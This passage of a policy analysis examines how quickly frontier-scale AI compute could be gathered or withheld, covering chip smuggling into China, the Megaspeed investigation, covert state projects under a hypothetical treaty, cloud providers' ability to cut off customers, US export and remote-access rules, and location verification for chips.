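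Those chips are relevant to how quickly compute could be gathered, whether or not any went to China. If a GB300, like a B200, is worth about 2.5 H100s, they come to about 44,000 H100e. One company under criminal investigation therefore received about as much compute in one month as all smugglers together brought into China in an average month of 2025. Once installed in a single cluster, the chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about a week.

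Governments were still investigating a year later. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed and said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations under the Trump administration (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Malaysia was checking for illegal chip re-exports and denied having cleared Megaspeed (Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026).

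Singapore's police had been investigating since February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says that there was insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences in Singapore, and that inquiries into the company and six other people continue. The ministry also complains that Supermicro gave the police limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US authorities brought little help.

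Two figures published since the scandal broke suggest that Epoch AI's April estimate may be too low. One comes from a report in The Information, cited by Grunewald, that the former chief executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relies on two people who know her. The allegation is unproven, and some of those chips may be Megaspeed's. If the allegation is true, one network moved about half as many chips as Epoch AI attributes to all smugglers through 2025.

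The other figure comes from Nanos and colleagues, who write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That much power would run about 1 million H100s at the Memphis ratio, or about 1.8 million H100e if all the chips were GB300s. Their figure dates from almost a year after Epoch AI's cut-off. If smuggling had continued at 40,000 H100e a month, Epoch AI's total would have reached 1.1 million by the end of November 2026, so the two sources are compatible.

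### From a country's total to one cluster

Smuggled chips are only part of the compute that Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk estimates the whole by source:

| Source | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
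| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk checked its total by estimating what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and again got about 2.8 million. As another check, a reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP). If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with a total of 1.8 million for the first three rows, which cover chips inside China.

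The mix has changed less since then than one would expect from US policy. In December 2025 the United States began to allow sales of the H200 to China, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered the country by November 2026. Smugglers brought in that much compute in an average month of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

These totals are a poor guide to how fast a single project could gather compute, because the chips belong to many owners. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei's chips are scattered among various developers and often defective, which makes large training runs much more difficult, though not impossible. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can repair them.

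At 40,000 H100e a month, a buyer who got every smuggled chip would need about eleven weeks to assemble a cluster of 100,000 H100e. A buyer who got a tenth of the flow would need about two years for a cluster that size, two and a half months for 10,000 H100e, and about a week for 1,000.

Black-market chip orders have mostly been small. One vendor told the New York Times in 2024 that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. The largest single deals in Epoch AI's list are for 2,400 and 4,800 chips, at about $120 million and $230 million. At 40% utilisation, 250 H100s would take almost four months to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban drafted by Scher and colleagues begins. With 2,400 H100s, it would take 12 days to reach that level and four months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The black market of 2024 and 2025 could therefore supply enough chips to break a low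 limit, but there is no public evidence that it ever supplied one buyer with a frontier-scale cluster.

Megaspeed alone accumulated over 100,000 chips, but it bought them openly, as an official Nvidia partner, and took almost three years. A project could instead rent smuggled chips, which would spare it from finding sellers itself. According to financing filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings.

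### A state that starts early

A state could set chips aside before an agreement takes effect, while holding them is still legal and nobody is counting carefully. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that if China began diverting chips a year in advance, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) outside the deal at its start, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

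The estimate assumes that China runs the effort competently and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. The scenario has about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median was 1.5 million when the scenario came out, before any allowance for later detection. In the scenario's branch with a covert project, that project has about 500,000.

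Half a million H100e could do 10^26 FLOP in six days. The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects a covert project of that size to progress slowly, because about half of the 200 million H100e, some 200 times as much compute, would be used for AI research in the open. It also thinks the project would very likely come to light eventually. The estimate covers only the period in which chips go missing, not the years in which somebody might find them.

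The upper end looks low compared with past smuggling. In 2025 alone, smugglers took about 2.4% of all the AI compute sold in the world up to then, by Epoch AI's estimates. They faced much weaker enforcement than Plan A assumes, and they left much evidence. But a state could also divert chips made in its own factories, which American officials would find harder to count. If the United States carried out the policies less competently than the estimate assumes, China could probably keep more than 1.4%.

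Much also depends on what counts as unambiguous evidence. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed are equivalent to about 111,000 H100e, more than 0.5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The parties still disagree about whether any are missing, despite an investigation of about two years, an inspection and an audit. This amount is well inside the AI Futures Project's range, and it has stayed in dispute for a year even though nobody planned it as a state secret.

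Larsen writes that many members of the scenario's team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that more work could improve the analysis a great deal. He also thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal came late, when AI was already speeding up AI research.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, some commenters accept the chip count but question whether it makes the world safe. One argues that researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, so that even 0.1% of the world's chips would be plenty. Another assumes that a human brain does about one petaFLOP per second, so 1.5 million H100e could match more than a million brains. This comparison supports little more than a general worry, because published estimates of the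 brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude and nobody knows how to turn that many chips into that many researchers.

A third reader, replying to the first commenter, asks what would keep the agreement stable if both governments learned of a very efficient algorithm. Each could run it secretly on chips the other did not know about, and neither could be sure that the other was refraining. Plan A's partial answer is to withhold algorithms rather than chips. This works only as long as a dangerous model, even with new algorithms, needs more compute than a covert project already has.

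## How fast a cloud provider can refuse or cut off a customer

A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to a rented chip without touching the hardware, because the chip stays in the provider's building. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that cloud customers get computing power only from moment to moment, so a provider can restrict it or shut it off at any stage. By contrast, someone who buys a chip, lawfully or from a smuggler, keeps it until someone physically takes it away.

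A cloud provider can end a rental in minutes, while a seller has no way to take back an ordinary chip it has sold. This is a large difference for anyone trying to stop a training run. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at his Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. That is a fair description of what a customer can calculate, but it leaves out the provider's ability to cut off access.

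Some customers own their machines and rent only floor space, power and cooling. The landlord can cut the power, but these customers can move their machines elsewhere.

The ability to cut off a customer is also of little use if the provider depends on that customer. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba, could in principle have cut Alibaba off at any time. But Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Few companies would cut off their lender unless a government they feared ordered them to.

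### Noticing, deciding and switching off

A cloud provider's time to deny compute is the time it takes to notice what a customer is doing, decide whether to stop serving them, and switch off their machines.

A cloud provider can switch off a customer's machines in minutes, and providers routinely do this to customers on spot rentals. Amazon gives these customers two minutes' warning before it takes a machine back, and Microsoft and Google give about 30 seconds. Stopping 10,000 chips should not take much longer than stopping ten, because the provider's software can send the same command to all of them.

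A customer that loses access to its chips can resume training elsewhere if it has a copy of its saved progress. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the data needed to resume training is about 10.7 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under two and a half hours. A day's notice therefore gives the customer time to copy all of it, unless the provider freezes the customer's storage first.

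Refusing a new customer is simpler than cutting off an existing one, since there is nothing to switch off and no partly trained model to save. Checking new customers need not delay honest ones much, because suppliers already negotiate large reservations privately and could check a customer's identity and owners during the negotiations. Once a customer is using the machines, nearly all of the delay in cutting them off comes from noticing the misuse and deciding to act.

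### What a provider can observe

Without reading a customer's data, a provider knows the name on the account, who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. If it runs the building and the network, it can also measure how much power the machines draw and how much data they exchange. Encryption can hide the content of that data, but the provider still has to know how many chip-hours to charge for.

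A provider can roughly estimate a customer's compute from the bill alone. At their full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H100s rented for 29 days could do 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At a realistic utilisation of 30% to 50%, they would do between 7 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers could double these figures. The provider can therefore tell that such a customer may be near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but not whether the customer has crossed it.

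Power use and network traffic help show what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips stay busy day and night for weeks. They exchange huge amounts of data with one another and very little with the outside world, and their power use tends to rise and fall together as they alternate between calculating and exchanging data. When chips answer users' questions, traffic with the outside world is constant and the load usually follows the users' waking hours. The 1.5-million-fold gap in communication that Scher and Thiergart calculated is large enough for even a crude meter to detect.

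Power use and network traffic do not show what a run is for. Scientific simulations can also keep thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks, and reinforcement learning can look partly like serving customers, because most of the chips are generating text. Even if a provider were sure that its customer was training a large language model, it would not know whether the run was authorised. That depends on a licence, a treaty or a contract, and a permitted run uses the same power and produces the same traffic as a forbidden one. The provider would have to find out who the customer is and what the customer is allowed to do.

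Providers do not always check their customers closely. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, this became known only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Reuters put the price at about $28,000, which would buy about 425 H100 chip-days at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour. That is roughly a seventieth of what a run of 10^24 FLOP needs. US law at the time did not generally treat renting out chips as an export, so Amazon had little legal reason to investigate such a small account.

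A larger customer would be much harder to overlook. Renting ten thousand H100s costs about $20 million a month, and somebody at the provider would have negotiated the contract. The provider would know the customer's size before training began, but might take weeks to establish that the run was forbidden.

### Documented cut-offs

The best-known cases in which a large provider cut off a customer involved websites, stored data and office software, not training runs. They are still useful evidence of how long a provider takes to act after a complaint or a government order.

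| Customer and provider | Complaint or order | Cut-off | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, Amazon | Inquiry from a US senator's staff, 30 November 2010 | 1 December 2010 | 1 |
| Parler, Amazon | Amazon's first complaints about violent posts, mid-November 2020 | Night of 10 January 2021 | About 55 |
| NSO Group, Amazon | Amnesty International's report on its spyware, 18 July 2021 | Confirmed 19 July 2021 | 1 |
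| Nayara Energy, Microsoft | EU sanctions, 18 July 2025 | 22 July 2025 | 4 |
| Israeli military unit, Microsoft | The Guardian's report on its surveillance, 6 August 2025 | Announced 25 September 2025 | 50 |

Amazon had complained to Parler, a social network, for weeks about posts that encouraged violence. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon took three days to decide to suspend the account and gave Parler a little over a day's notice. Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. On 21 January a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, because the contract also allowed immediate suspension. The law caused almost no delay. Amazon was still willing to keep Parler as a customer for most of the eight weeks between its first complaint and the suspension.

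Microsoft took longer to establish the facts. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft brought in an outside law firm and, seven weeks after the article, disabled some of the unit's services. It said its investigators had not read the customer's data but had used business records, including figures on the Israeli defence ministry's storage use in the Netherlands. This supports the view that a provider can learn enough from its own records to act, although Microsoft began looking at the right ones only after the story was published. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well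 before the cut-off.

A provider may cut off a customer within days of a government order, even when it is unclear how far the order applies, and may have to restore service soon after. This happened to Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU put Nayara under sanctions on 18 July 2025, and four days later it lost access to Microsoft's email and other services, although India had imposed no such sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month.

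Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks after an inquiry from a senator's staff, without any court order. It said the site had broken its terms of service. Amazon also acted within about a day against NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, after Amnesty International described how NSO was using Amazon's services.

In the fast cases, the provider acted one to four days after a government's move or a damaging report. Parler and the Israeli unit kept their services for about seven or eight weeks after the first complaint, longer than the 29 days that 10,000 H100s need to perform 10^25 FLOP. These five cases are a small sample, and they may be unrepresentative because they were public controversies. Providers may drop other customers quietly, and outsiders cannot tell how long that takes.

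A customer training a large model would probably pay far more than a website does, which gives the provider a reason to hesitate before cutting it off. But the customer would also lose more if it were cut off. WikiLeaks found another host within hours and Parler was back online in five weeks, whereas a customer that lost thousands of connected chips in 2026 could have waited months for replacements.

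### Checks on customers under US law

A know-your-customer rule requires a provider to establish who its customer is, before or while serving them. Banks have long had to follow such rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government impose them on companies that rent out AI compute, so that the government would learn of new risks earlier and could respond to particular customers.

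The Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, reported that officials planned to issue final rules by the end of that year. Officials never issued them, and in June 2026 CNAS (2026) wrote that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share that information with the government.

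Both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed such checks, so opposition between the parties does not explain the delay. Narrower requirements have appeared instead. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows licensed exports of some advanced chips to China if the recipient screens its customers and prevents unauthorised remote access. Another rule, which took effect in November 2026, requires data centres to investigate whether their customers have owners in China or certain other countries.

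### What Chinese companies may rent

For years, Chinese companies could generally rent American chips that they were not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley's summary *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. The bureau concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

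Congress has been slow to change the law. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill, which would extend export controls to remote use, was still pending in early December. The think tank IAPS's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

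Without waiting for the act, the Commerce Department filed a new rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States that will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. If a data centre starts serving such customers only after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point.

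Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. One H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban drafted by Scher and colleagues, and just over a year to reach 10^25. The rule therefore covers large training runs but not some smaller ones that a strict international agreement would forbid. It counts chips together when they are in data centres linked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading them across several buildings.

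This changes the legal position of a Chinese firm that trains a model on chips lawfully exported to Malaysia. A data centre now needs a licence to provide that much compute, and a training run that depends on an unlicensed data centre is unauthorised.

The rule gives data centres that were already serving such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. In that time, a customer with 10,000 H100s could do three runs of 10^25 FLOP. A data centre that carries on without a licence faces "future export restrictions", which would hurt a provider that needs more chips but would not stop it from using the ones it already has. Customers also saw tighter rules coming. Four days before the department filed the rule, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to secure access abroad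 while they could.

Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are open to dispute. If data centres challenge the rule in court, the delay could exceed 90 days.

The rule still has two large exceptions. It does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, and it does not restrict data centres inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so the bureau has few tools to limit remote access to chips there.

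Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. ByteDance appears to account for most of this, with rentals equal to roughly 60,000 top-end Blackwell chips by the end of the year (range 10,000 to 200,000). At 2.5 H100s per chip, the central figure is about 150,000 H100e. If these chips were in a single cluster, they could do 10^25 FLOP in two days. Some may be used for other work, however, because ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business.

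The US government may be leaving this access open deliberately. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that doing so lets the government observe what Chinese companies are doing, keeps customers for American providers and preserves leverage for later. The argument has some force, because the government could not threaten to cut off customers who had already moved to suppliers beyond its reach. But it depends on the government seeing enough and acting soon enough, and the record on customer checks gives little reason for confidence in either.

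### How much of China's compute this affects

Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's earlier figures give a share of about 52%, with 36% from chips rented outside China and 16% from smuggled chips.

The rented share is therefore larger and much easier to withhold. If every foreign provider obeyed an order to stop serving Chinese companies, China could lose access to more than a third of its AI compute within days. The same order would have no effect on smuggled chips already running in Shenzhen. The exception for recommender systems, the 90-day period and any licences the bureau grants will make the loss smaller and slower. Some providers may also ignore the rule, especially if they have already bought all the chips they need.

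### Sharing information among providers

The main weakness of relying on cloud providers is that no provider sees what a customer rents elsewhere. A customer with 5,000 H100s at each of two companies looks half its real size to each. Splitting the work makes training less efficient, but methods for training over slow connections have reduced that loss.

Providers could share the names of large customers and the number of chips each one rents, either with one another or with a government office that adds up each customer's total. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in the House in June 2026, would take a small step in this direction. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, it would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Voluntary reports would help if a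 provider was already suspicious, but not much if each provider saw only an ordinary-sized customer.

Sharing information about reservations can harm competition. A large reservation can reveal that a company is about to train a new model, and many cloud providers develop models themselves or invest in companies that do. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft exchanged this information directly, they would learn about their rivals' plans. They could also use it to win over one another's customers or keep prices high, so the exchange could break antitrust law. Reporting to a government office would reduce this risk, because providers would not see one another's figures.

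A scheme in which cloud providers reported large customers to a government office would still put privacy at risk. The office would hold a list of who was doing large amounts of computing, including companies and universities that had done nothing wrong, and a leak could expose all of them. In the United States, a provider that monitored customers on the government's behalf might also count as a government agent under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches without a warrant. Billing records generally have weaker constitutional protection than the contents of a customer's files, so a scheme limited to names, chip numbers and dates would be easier to defend than one that required providers to inspect what customers were running.

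Banking offers a precedent for sharing and reporting suspicions about customers. American banks may share information with one another about suspected money laundering, and the law protects them from lawsuits when they do. They must also report suspicious activity to the Treasury, generally within 30 days of first detecting it. If cloud providers had the same deadline, a 29-day training run could finish before the report was due. Providers would need to report large rentals when the customer signed the contract, before anything suspicious had happened, which would mean reporting many lawful customers.

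## How export rules and controls built into chips withhold compute

A seller cannot switch off an ordinary chip once a customer has installed it, so export rules restrict sales. A ban on sales can stop new deliveries in a day, but all the chips already in use keep running.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. The H20s that Chinese companies had already installed kept working.

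### What a ban does to a stock of chips

A ban's effect grows as other countries add chips and the barred buyer's chips wear out or become outdated. Chips wear out slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year, though some of the chips that failed in Meta's run probably worked again after a restart or repair.

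Companies retire chips mostly because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. In early 2025 Meta expected most of its servers to stay useful for five and a half years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five. These are accounting estimates, but rental prices support them. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and customers were still paying $2.74 an hour to rent one in October 2026. A buyer barred from getting new chips has even more reason to keep old ones running.

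Suppose a country that makes no chips has 1 million H100e at the end of 2026, when the world has about 50 million, and every supplier then stops selling to it. The table is based on the assumptions that the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, that the country would otherwise have kept pace, and that it loses 9% of its chips each year.

| Years after the ban | World stock (H100e) | Country's stock without a ban | Country's stock with a ban | Share of world stock with a ban | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run with a ban |
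|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 million | 1 million | 1 million | 2% | 2.9 days |
| 1 | 130 million | 2.6 million | 910,000 | 0.7% | 3.2 days |
| 2 | 340 million | 6.8 million | 830,000 | 0.2% | 3.5 days |
| 3 | 880 million | 17.6 million | 750,000 | 0.09% | 3.9 days |

After three years the country has less than a twentieth of the compute it would have had, so the ban does a great deal to keep it from leading in AI. But its chips need only one more day than before to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Even if it lost 20% of its chips a year, the run would take less than six days. A sales ban therefore does very little to enforce a fixed limit on training against someone who already has chips. Better training methods would also let the same chips produce better models each year.

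A ban withholds even less compute when chips are smuggled in. Smugglers brought an estimated 40,000 H100e a month into China in 2025. In the first year, smuggling at that rate would bring the country in the example over five times as many chips as it lost.

### From the H20 to the H200

American rules on chip sales to China have changed direction several times since April 2025.

| Date | Change | Effect on sales |
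|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US government requires a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | It promises licences and starts granting them, in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government | Looser |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department issues a rule for case-by-case approval | Looser |
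| November 2026 | The department requires licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Tighter |
| December 2026 | Congressional negotiators put a ban on Blackwell-class sales into the annual defence bill | Tighter, if it passes |

The H20 restriction took effect at once. Loosening a rule took much longer to have an effect, because officials still had to grant each licence, China had to let the chips in and customers had to want them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

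The H200 followed a similar course. In July 2026, seven months after Trump's announcement, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August under its own import licences, but most of each company's allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

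The US approved far more chips for sale than were delivered. On 20 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of almost 580,000 Nvidia AI chips to China, as quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), gives a total of 879,000 for Nvidia and AMD from December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked for 3.4 million. Tencent was approved for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000.

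Most of the 580,000 are probably H200s, though some may be weaker models. If all were H200s and one buyer had them in a single cluster, they could do 10^26 FLOP in five days. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the government's records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 H200s in China by November is a better guide to what Chinese developers could use. The US government could still stop approved chips that have not left the warehouse.

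*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s, even under licence, by early December. It also describes the AI Overwatch Act, the part of the defence bill that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. At the current growth rate, the world's compute would quadruple in those 18 months.

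A companion bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. It would give allied countries 150 days to align their own rules. It would work more slowly than a chip ban, because it would limit how fast China can increase its own chip production but leave its existing factories and chips in place.

Chip makers can also restrict who gets chips. Nvidia now requires neoclouds to name their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. It can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). While supply is short, a company that loses its place in Nvidia's queue may wait months for another, even if it can legally buy the chips.

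### Checking where a chip is

Export rules depend on knowing where chips go after the sale. Tao Burga of IFP told AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no reliable way to find out. Location verification is a technical check of roughly where a chip is, based on how quickly it answers a signal:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
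2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which shows which chip's key produced it.
4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways. If *t* is the round trip in milliseconds, then

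maximum distance = 200 km × *t* / 2

A reply after 1 millisecond means that the chip is at most 100 km away. A cautious regulator would assume signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 km. Indirect cable routes and busy equipment add delay, which can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer. Replies to several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

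Checking a chip's location by how quickly it replies to a server often doesn't require great precision. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the nearest part of China, so a round trip through fibre would take almost 20 milliseconds, and a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is not in China. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds. Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, put the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough even for Hanoi, but the server would have to be near the chip.

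Satellite positioning is more precise, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that signal delay is harder to falsify. IAPS also considers it feasible and fairly cheap to add a location check based on signal delay to chips in the near future with software alone.

A quick reply shows that a device holding the chip's key was within a certain distance at that moment, and if the key has stayed secret, that device is the chip. A missing reply proves much less, since the chip may be broken, switched off or disconnected. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip or what it is calculating. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The check would give the same result in both cases. It can help catch smugglers,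 but it would not have flagged Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba, because those chips were where they were supposed to be.

### CSET's comparison of methods

Jacob Feldgoise and other CSET researchers compared ways of locating exported chips in a report he discussed in an October 2026 interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). They considered physical inspections, mailing chips in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software and three kinds of remote location check. They thought a good method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and checks based on signal delay met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

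The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods. In every scenario, delay checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Feldgoise still thinks delay checks have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. He also says nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

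A server can repeat a delay check every hour, while inspectors might visit once a year, so the check could shorten the time between a chip's disappearance and the first evidence of it from months to hours. But it cannot stop the chip, and once the chip is inside China, American officials have little power to recover it. The main benefit is that the bureau could act against the buyer's next order.

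Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software for monitoring chips in data centres that was announced in December 2025, can already do part of this. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but it gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The software already covers more than 100,000 data centre chips and uses signal delay and other data from the servers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Even if all of those were Blackwell chips, they would come to about 250,000 H100e, or half a percent of the world's stock.

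### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the companies and delay checks. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the act might not lead to delay checks.

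Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the deadlines in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026:

- Within one year of the act becoming law, the department must require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export or move abroad.
- Within the same year, it must issue a rule on reporting chips whose location a company can no longer confirm, and any signs of tampering.
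- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms. It then has up to two more years to require them, if it wants to.

The earlier version gave the department 180 days for the first two tasks. Rehman, who has no legal training, criticises the delay and objects that the act calls for "periodic" inspections, which a company could prepare for, instead of surprise visits. The deadlines are upper limits, so the department could act sooner.

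If the act becomes law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first requirement might not apply until December 2027. At current growth, the world would add about 80 million H100e in the meantime. The stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. The act would also not cover chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

Congress came close to passing the act in early December. Lawmakers had been working since the summer to add it, along with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts, to the annual defence bill, and Beijing had denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

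AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the negotiated bill came out on 8 December with all three acts in it. Both chambers still had to vote on it. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) mentions fears that Congress would link the bill to a temporary budget measure at the end of the year, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown. The negotiators may have changed the March deadlines.

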